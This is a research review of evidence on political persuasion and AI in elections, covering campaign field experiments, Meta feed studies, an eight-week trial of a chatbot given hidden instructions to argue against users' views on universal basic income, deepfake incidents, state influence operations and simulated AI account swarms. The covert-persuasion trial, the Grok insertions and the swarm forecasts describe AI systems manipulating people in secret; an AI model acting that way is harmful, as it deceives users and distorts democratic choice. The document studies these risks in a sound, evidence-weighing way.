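*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns that contacted voters by mail, phone, advertising or a visit to the door. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments with a canvassing organisation, which increased the evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. Contact in the last two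 months before an election persuaded about 1 voter in 800 by the pooled estimate, and about 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

This result holds even for voters the campaigns reached. Where they could, Kalla and Broockman measured the effect on people the campaign had contacted, and in their own experiments canvassers spoke to voters face to face. They argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and party labels tell most of them how to vote. Campaigns do persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where there are no party labels to follow. They also seem to persuade people many months before a general election, but that effect fades before election day.

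The lack of a visible effect in these experiments can't be explained by the two sides' campaigns cancelling each other out. The experiments compared individual voters whom a campaign contacted with others it left alone, chosen at random. The opposing campaign didn't know which voters were in which group, so it couldn't aim its reply at the contacted voters.

Campaigns could win votes close to election day in one case, when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put a lot of work into finding people who might change their minds. The canvassing group Working America did this by running experiments early in the campaign to see which voters it could move. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition would have, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). AI might make this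 kind of testing cheaper. Kalla and Broockman also accept that campaigns could develop more persuasive messages than the ones in their data, so the near-zero average effect does not prove that chatbots would fail too.

### Large advertising campaigns

One pollster complained that field experiments like these resemble testing the health effects of a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by testing an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden before the 2020 election. It targeted 1.7 million voters in five closely contested states and withheld the advertisements from a random control group of nearly 290,000. The campaign delivered an average of 754 advertisements to each person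 in the targeted group.

The campaign did not change overall turnout, with an estimated effect of −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't measure how people voted, so the trial does not show whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate. The results also suggest that influencing turnout this way is expensive, and Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect that election.

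In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users who kept the advertisements saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations on opinions of Trump.

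This is strong evidence against the idea that online advertisements transformed that election, but it is a weaker test of persuasion than it appears. People mostly saw advertisements from their own party. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Even if each party's advertisements worked, removing both could also leave the total vote unchanged because their effects could cancel out.

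When Allcott and colleagues looked at each party's supporters separately, they estimated that the advertisements on Facebook had gained the user's own party a net 2 votes per 100 users. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. They concluded that the political impact was minimal at best, but that the advertisements were so cheap that even a very small effect could have repaid their cost.

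### Changing what people see on Facebook

The same partnership between Meta and outside academics also tested changes to users' feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the ones Meta's software picked. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and untrustworthy content made up more of what they saw. In another experiment, researchers removed most reshared posts for three months. Users saw far less political news and knew less about the news, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. A third experiment reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. The Niskanen Center reports that none of the three experiments changed people's political attitudes.

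Leaving the platforms had little effect either. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were paid to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. They participated less in politics, mainly online. Those who left Facebook seem to have known less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. The same feed can therefore both inform and misinform people, and a study that measured only false beliefs would miss the knowledge people lost by leaving.

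*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of misinformation. For three months around the election, the researchers filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, removing posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%. The researchers detected no change on either platform in any of the ten outcomes, which included belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. They also found no effect among the heaviest consumers of these sources, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

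In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the university's Marian-Andrei Rizoiu warns against reading too much into this result. For the average Facebook user, the change removed only about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. False posts stayed in the feed if fact-checkers had caught their source fewer than twice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing the known worst sources for three months changes little for most people. It can't show what years of exposure do, or what would happen if the amount of false content rose sharply.

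#### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's normal feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that this undermines part of the experiment with the newest-first feed, because its control group had the normal feed, which Meta changed partway through. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

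Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the newest-first feed. If the share in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the share in the normal feed was about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have been about 78, and the difference would have been about 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the experiment had already been running for nearly six weeks on election day and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.

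The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary software shields people from misinformation, but it casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes. People with the newest-first feed saw more untrustworthy content than the control group, yet their attitudes did not differ detectably. Without the emergency changes, the two groups would have seen more similar feeds and had even less reason to differ in their attitudes.

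The experiment that removed untrustworthy sources used comparison feeds that Meta had already cleaned up, so removing the same sources from an ordinary feed might have had a larger effect. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't announce changes to their software, so a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it.

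### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

These trials all tested posts, advertisements or human campaigners. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to push a political position. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

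The researchers built their own chatbot service, which could search the web, write code and talk aloud like a commercial one. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants could bring along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

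- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open-persuasion group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

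The chatbot's hidden instructions were to look for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation and add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

The researchers picked UBI because opinions on it should have been easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. It also resembles a ballot measure, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in ballot measure votes.

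| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in hypothetical votes on a $1,500-a-month UBI | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments did. The hidden arguments had about the same effect as campaign advertisements have on opinions of a candidate.

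The hidden arguments may not have worked at all. The researchers call the effect of 0.034 statistically significant because their planned test looked only for movement in the direction the chatbot had argued. The confidence interval just touches zero, and the effect was not significant in any of the seven weekly surveys during the trial. For the hypothetical vote, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The trial does clearly rule out a hidden effect close to the size of the open conversation's effect.

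#### How often the chatbot raised the subject

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news summary for all three groups and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had come across UBI at least once. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

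The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect on everyone assigned to the stealth group, including those the arguments never reached. To estimate the effect on those they did reach, called the complier effect, the researchers divided by the share who heard an argument because of their assignment:

> complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share reached because of the assignment
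>
> 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The paper reports 0.068 because it uses unrounded numbers. To see why division works, imagine 100 people in the stealth group. If the chatbot's arguments reach 51 of them and move each by 0.067 SD, and the other 49 don't move, the group's average is 0.034 SD.

The share is 51% rather than 60% because it counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, and some of the others heard UBI mentioned without that argument. The method assumes that these mentions had no effect. If they had some effect, the true figure for people the chatbot reached would be a little lower, about 0.057 SD when dividing by 0.60.

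#### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

The chatbot made its arguments to only about half of the stealth group, which accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. If those people had moved about as far as people who had the open conversation, the stealth group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that, so the arguments also had only about a fifth of the effect on the people who heard them.

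One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were short. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open-persuasion conversation. The effects of the hidden arguments also had more time to fade, because participants in the open-persuasion group rated UBI immediately after their conversation. Among people who had a conversation suited to raising UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated complier effect was 0.14 SD, which is twice the overall figure but two fifths of 0.36 SD. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and these people chose their own conversations, so it gives only a rough idea of how much fading matters.

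People who were expected to hear the arguments more often did not seem to change their minds more. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the trial to estimate how often they would hear about UBI. The third with the highest estimates went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but their views moved no further. This is weak evidence that extra exposure makes no difference, because the average effect was only 0.034 SD and even a doubling between the two groups would be hard to detect.

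Velez and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that their models were bad at persuading. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

#### Hidden slant on a subject people are already discussing

Another test on the same service was less reassuring. In the first weeks, before the UBI trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD, five times as much as the hidden arguments about UBI. The effect shrank to about 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

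People who had talked to the slanted chatbot were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. A hidden slant can therefore affect both people's own opinions and what they think experts believe.

The researchers had not registered this pilot in advance, and participants had to discuss the assigned subject. But it suggests that hidden persuasion is weak because it is hard to move from an unrelated conversation to the political subject, not because it is secret. A company would have more influence over people who raised the subject themselves, but people rarely raise politics. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

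#### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers if its chatbot secretly persuades them, and that more forceful arguments would be easier to notice.

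The commercial penalty is still hypothetical. The stealth group trusted the service as much as the other groups did and did not send significantly fewer messages, though the payments gave them a reason to keep using it. The difference was 0.13 SD, so many people probably noticed nothing. Outside checks may be a better safeguard, because a chatbot can push a position only through its answers, which auditors can examine.

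#### Limits in both directions

Several features of the trial made persuasion easier. Opinions on UBI should be easy to change, payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the service to create more opportunities for persuasion. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a major election.

Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately gave the model restrained instructions. They did not train it to persuade or give it slanted sources to search, both of which a determined company might do. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks beforehand and knew the study might show them persuasive material. A company could also slant answers on many issues at once, though this would give auditors more chances to notice.

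Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people invited signed up, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. The trial also did not test what may be the most likely use of persuasive chatbots, a campaign openly offering one to voters who are free to ignore it. The open conversation in this study took place in a paid survey, so the 0.36 SD result has the same weakness as the other survey results.

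### From one person to an electorate

Velez and colleagues argue that assessments of AI persuasion should measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, as well as how much it persuades them. They draw partly on work by Chen, Kalla and others on assessing the risk that chatbots pose to democracies.

That earlier work used Claude 3.5 and found it about as persuasive as human campaign messages. In the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But advertisements are much more persuasive in surveys than in real elections. A campaign can therefore use these survey results to choose which message to show once it has a voter's attention, but can learn little from them about how many votes the message will win.

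The formula for the average shift in opinion combines these considerations. For example, suppose a campaign in a state with 4 million voters offers a chatbot that argues for its candidate, and every 100 people who talk to it produce 5 extra votes if the election is the same day. The table shows how many votes the campaign gains at different levels of reach and persistence.

| Share of voters who talk to it | 15% of the effect lasts | 50% lasts | All of it lasts |
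| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (4,000 people) | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| 1% (40,000 people) | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% (400,000 people) | 3,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

For the middle cell, the calculation is 4,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1,000. The 15% column roughly matches the share of the chatbots' effect on policy views that remained after five to ten months. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double every number in the table, but reaching 10% of voters instead of 0.1% would multiply the result by a hundred. Five votes per 100 conversations is probably too high for a general election, given how little effect canvassers have had.

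Unlike a campaign, a company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience. If 1 million voters in the same state use its chatbot, and hidden instructions gain 1 vote per 100 users, as the UBI trial's central estimate suggests, the company would gain 10,000 votes. That is as many as a campaign would gain if it talked to 400,000 voters and kept half the effect. The company's figure already accounts for users who never come across the subject, because it is based on an intent-to-treat effect.

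But few people would change their minds about a well-known candidate as easily as about UBI. If the effect on votes were a tenth as large, the gain would be 1,000 votes. The trial's own uncertainty is even wider, since its confidence interval for the hypothetical vote includes both no effect and a gain of 37,000 votes.

A small effect does not settle the argument. Velez and colleagues accept that a shift of the size they found could matter in a close election. If a candidate won the invented state by 800 votes, a gain of 1,000 for the other side would have reversed the result. Field experiments can't rule out effects this small. Aggarwal and colleagues studied 2 million people, and their estimate of turnout still had a margin of error of more than 0.2 percentage points, which is more than 8,000 people out of 4 million voters.

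The same reply applies to any small influence on voters, such as a candidate's late visit or rain on election day. It supports the claim that AI could occasionally tip a close race, which is much weaker than the claim that whoever controls a chatbot can choose the winner. But a hidden slant in a chatbot differs from most small influences because it would push all of a company's users in the same direction, and rival campaigns couldn't answer arguments they didn't know about.

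## Case records: AI in elections and influence operations since 2023

Campaigns, governments and ordinary users have used generative AI in elections since at least 2023, and researchers and journalists have kept records of the resulting content.

### Counting incidents in 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and several groups tried to list the uses of AI in them. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) is a global tally by IPIE, the consortium that also pooled the experiments on AI-made falsehoods. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database kept by the magazine WIRED. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, mapped election deepfakes in *Spitting Images*. In *When it comes to understanding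 AI's impact on elections* (2025), Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta describe an archive they built at New York University. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only cases that had gone viral, and Simon and Altay cite its totals.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPIE | Political uses of generative AI reported in the media, in 50 countries | 215 |
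| German Marshall Fund | Images, audio and video, but not text, that journalists, experts or fact-checkers had noticed since September 2023 | 133 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Every case in WIRED's database, including jokes and open uses | 78 |
| Brennen and colleagues | AI in political communications, including local races | 71 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes only: 16 cases in the UK election, 11 in the EU and French elections | 27 |

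The totals differ mainly because the definitions of a case differ. If someone posts ten deepfakes that tell the same story, for example, the German Marshall Fund counts them as one case, and it doesn't count AI-written articles at all.

Estimates of the share of elections involved have the same problem. IPIE found incidents in 80% of its countries. An earlier Turing Institute study, summarised in King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. But that study looked only for interference, not for every political use of AI, and some of the elections had not yet taken place. IPIE's 80% also reflects few incidents per country, since it found 215 in 40 countries, or about five in each.

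Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of their 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. IPIE classed 69% of its 215 incidents as harmful. The two figures are compatible because AI can cause harm without anyone intending to deceive, as when a chatbot gives wrong voting information by mistake. But the 69% depends on which incidents journalists chose to cover and how they portrayed them. IPIE's press release (2025) describes these incidents as "portrayed as having a harmful role", and a fake is more newsworthy than a translated speech. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although IPIE included uses that were meant to inform voters.

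All these lists are incomplete. Brennen and colleagues had to search Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for a small line that read "digitally created", because the platforms left the AI labels out of the data that researchers can download. Political consultants submitted very few examples, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. A team at Purdue University that also collected posts by ordinary users found just under 500 examples going back to 2017, but Brennen and colleagues think the real number is far higher.

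Shares are more useful than totals for judging whether AI flooded these elections, because they compare AI content with everything else. Simon and Altay collected several. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content that fact-checkers examined. Meta said AI accounted for less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the year's elections. These figures probably miss AI-written text that nobody recognised, but there would have to be a great deal of it for AI's share to be large.

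None of these numbers measures an effect on votes. Trackers count each fake once, whether a hundred people or ten million saw it, and they contain no data on how those people would otherwise have voted.

### Would a large effect have been visible?

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up even in poor data, for example as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in 2024 but not subtler ones.

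The argument works for very large effects, but it relies too heavily on polls. Polls often miss the result by a few points for ordinary reasons, which could hide a one-point shift. Comparing polls with the result would also miss a larger shift that happened early, because only a late shift would show up as a polling error. If a deepfake turned voters against a candidate in September, the October polls would already include the damage and could match the result.

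The Turing Institute also found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected an election result in 2024. Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* (2025) gives two main reasons: there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both are good reasons to expect a small effect, but the institute relied on published reports, which could hardly have revealed one.

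Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even the deceptive cases didn't need AI. They estimated that hiring an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert to make each one would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or wrongly captioned videos, as AI fakes. The argument is convincing for the fakes of 2024, which were mostly single recordings or pictures. It is less convincing for anything that requires thousands of different items, since a few hundred dollars each soon adds up, and it doesn't apply to chatbots that hold conversations. Hiring an actor also adds a witness who could reveal how the fake was made.

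### Slovakia, New Hampshire and a parody of Kamala Harris

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the case most often cited as an election swung by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip spread in which the leader of a liberal, pro-European party seemed to discuss rigging the election. In another fake clip, he seemed to be planning to raise the price of beer. His party lost to the party of Robert Fico, whom many describe as pro-Russian.

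The case for harm is serious because the clip appeared so close to the vote that voters had little time to hear a correction and its effect had little time to fade. The clip, its timing, its spread and the election result are documented, but the claim that the clip changed the result is an inference. Simon and Altay cite Nadal and Jančárik, who think this inference ignores Slovaks' distrust of institutions and the real demand for Fico's message. Those conditions could explain Fico's victory without the clip, but they could also have made voters more willing to believe it, so they don't rule out an effect. Settling the question would have required surveying the same voters before and after the clip appeared and finding out who had heard it.

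In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician hired by a political consultant created the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* puts the number of recipients at up to 20,000. Kapoor and Narayanan note that regulators fined the perpetrator $6 million, and that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording.

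The evidence that the call was meant to suppress votes is much stronger than the evidence that it did. Nobody knows how many recipients listened to the end, believed it and stayed at home. If one in a hundred had, the call would have prevented 200 votes. That number would rarely matter in a presidential primary but could decide a council seat.

A third case suggests that human influencers mattered more than the technology. In 2024 a parody video used a fake voice of Kamala Harris, and some people reposted it without saying it was a parody. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the Turing Institute's final report, states that the video's spread peaked after Elon Musk shared it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. For another fake, of a Secret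 Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the top ten included three news organisations and a fact-checker. They shared it to expose it, but probably also showed it to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

The same summary mentions a survey in which 48% of Americans felt that political deepfakes had influenced their voting decision. This figure is almost useless as a measure of the deepfakes' effect, because people are poor judges of what influenced them and many may have been thinking of deepfakes they had only heard about.

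Some damage doesn't depend on changing votes. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom reported distress. That distress is documented, but the claim that such attacks will discourage women from standing for office is still a prediction, though a plausible one. In the same election, a real candidate faced abuse after people wrongly decided from an edited-looking photograph that he was AI-generated, even though no deepfake was involved.

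### State-backed operations

The best evidence on whether foreign influence operations change minds predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) linked Americans' Twitter feeds to surveys the same people took during the 2016 campaign, to test whether those who had potentially seen more posts from Russian accounts changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump, and posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones.

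The study was observational, so differences between the two groups could have hidden a small effect. It also can't detect indirect effects, such as those of the extensive news coverage the operation later received. But it is a much more direct test than counting posts, and it doesn't support the claim that the Russian accounts swung the election.

AI could change this by making propaganda easier to produce or more effective. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its articles were about as persuasive after the change as before.

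That is good evidence that a real propagandist became more productive without losing quality, something earlier experiments had only suggested was possible. It doesn't show that the site reached more readers or gained influence.

Other operations have used AI badly. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) describes CopyCop, a Russian-linked network that pasted real news stories into chatbots and had them rewritten to suit its aims. CopyCop published many articles with its chatbot instructions still in the text, and they attracted little engagement. But Russian media influencers passed some of its material on to tens of thousands of users.

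Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on a more recent operation, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write in their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets were publishing it.

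This is a partial exception to the sceptics' point about the cost of reaching people, because a convincing freelance reporter can get a story to an outlet's existing readers, though small outlets may have had few.

OpenAI also benefits from announcing that it has stopped an operation, because this makes the company seem vigilant, and it can report only the operations it caught. It knows better than anyone else what people asked ChatGPT to write, but it must rely on public traces to learn what happened to the text afterwards. Its reports are therefore strong evidence that operators use AI, but much weaker evidence of how many operations exist or how well they work.

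### The 2026 midterms

AI was far more common in the 2026 American midterm campaign than in any earlier one. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) names the Democrat James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

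These results make it hard to claim that AI ads can decide elections on their own, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. If a party would have lost a race by eight points and its ads gained it one, it would still lose by seven, and the ads would look like a failure. The result would look much the same if the ads had disgusted voters and lost the party a point. Campaigns could measure the ads' effect by showing them in some randomly chosen areas and not others.

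Campaigns also began using chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such a system can hold thousands of conversations in a day. A typical professional canvasser in the persuasion experiments had held about 10,000 in a career, which the system could match in less than a week.

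This is the first large-scale use of the open campaign chatbots that performed well in survey experiments, but the number of conversations doesn't show how many voters ignored the messages. The campaigns could use their records to calculate reply rates and, if they chose at random which voters to text, effects on turnout. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

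Early assessments of the election as a whole are limited. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, found that the election results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. This finding is relevant to fears of unrest but does not show whether AI changed opinions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on an expert meeting held days before the vote, so it could not assess the outcome. Bode and Groome write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

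### Forecasts about coordinated AI accounts

The most alarming warnings concern "AI swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, adapt to the reactions they get and work towards a shared goal while looking like unconnected people. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. Older bots mostly repeated slogans, and most bot activity in the 2024 UK election was still of that kind. But the Turing Institute found one campaign in the United States that used AI-enhanced software to create fake profiles on X that wrote posts and liked and reposted each other's content.

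Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social network to study how such campaigns might unfold, with up to 100,000 AI agents. Some agents play ordinary users, while others play operators who push a campaign's message under the guidance of a hidden manager. A post can affect a simulated user only if the feed shows it, the user encounters it and an AI judge evaluates it. A rule set in advance then determines whether the user's opinion changes, and by how much. The researchers run the simulation with and without the operators:

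> directional lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement without them

The simulation can show where a campaign might fail, for example because the feed never shows its posts. It doesn't measure how persuasive a real swarm would be, because the size of the effect depends on the researchers' rule for how much each post changes opinion. Doubling that change would make the campaign look more powerful. Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

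Warnings about swarms are therefore forecasts, like the claim about the midterms in The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Testing them would require a platform to identify a swarm and give researchers records of which real users saw its posts. If nearly all the engagement came from the swarm's own accounts, the forecast would fail because the swarm had reached few real users. If many real users saw the posts, researchers could repeat the 2016 Twitter study, comparing changes in those users' opinions with changes among similar people who hadn't seen the posts. They should also ask people how popular they think the swarm's opinion is, since a swarm might change that impression before it changes anyone's own view.

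### Does a quiet 2024 mean little risk?

The sceptics deserve credit for predicting the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Simon, Altay and Mercier, predicted that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse". Kapoor and Narayanan point out that similar alarms accompanied the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The sceptics' reasons, such as people's limited attention, still apply.

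But 2024 was a weak test of what AI can do, because campaigns used so little of it. If $187 million is more than 3,000 times what was spent on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, that spending was less than about $62,000. Simon and Altay put spending on Google and Meta campaign ads during the presidential election at $1.35 billion, over 20,000 times as much. The $62,000 probably leaves out many ads whose makers didn't disclose their use of AI. Even if the true figure was a hundred times higher, it would have been less than half of one percent of the $1.35 billion.

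*Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes this restraint partly to the legal and reputational risks of getting caught, which led influencers and political consultants to make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote their own side. These risks can fall quickly once deceptive use becomes common, and the jump in spending suggests that they have. A foreign government operating in secret also has less of a reputation to protect.

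The tools have also changed since 2024, when the fakes were mostly one-off recordings and images. The newer worry is about chatbots, which by 2026 were more persuasive than professional canvassers in survey experiments. The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* lists advances in persuasive AI tools among its reasons for warning against complacency. The 2026 midterms are a somewhat better test because AI use was much heavier, and there was still no obvious effect on the results. But no one has yet published a measurement of that effect, so the evidence suggests that it has probably been small so far, not that AI is harmless.

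AI should also make the least difference in national elections, where voters already know the candidates and thousands of journalists are watching. Stockwell expects a higher risk in local races, where voters may be more open-minded and there are fewer fact-checkers. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages circulate. The Turing Institute has already found AI misinformation aimed at local American candidates, but every list in the table above could easily miss a fake that only a local paper reports.

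## Audits and usage records: what chatbots tell people who ask them for facts

In most of the experiments and campaigns described so far, somebody wanted to change what people believed. A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody intends it to, by giving a wrong answer to an honest question.

### How an audit works

An auditor chooses a list of questions, puts them to one or more chatbots and grades the answers. The error rate is an average over that list, so it depends heavily on how many hard questions the list contains. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of easy questions wrong and 40% of hard ones. If a tenth of the questions are hard, the error rate is

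> 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

If half are hard, the error rate is 21%, although the chatbot is the same.

The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, an audit from the 2024 UK general election, used 100 questions with checkable answers. The questions came from fact-checkers, who pick claims that already look doubtful, and from election guides, which mostly cover settled matters, so they are not a sample of what voters ask.

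Chatbots' answers can also change from one day to the next, so an audit that asks each question once may get a different result the following week. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers these changes.

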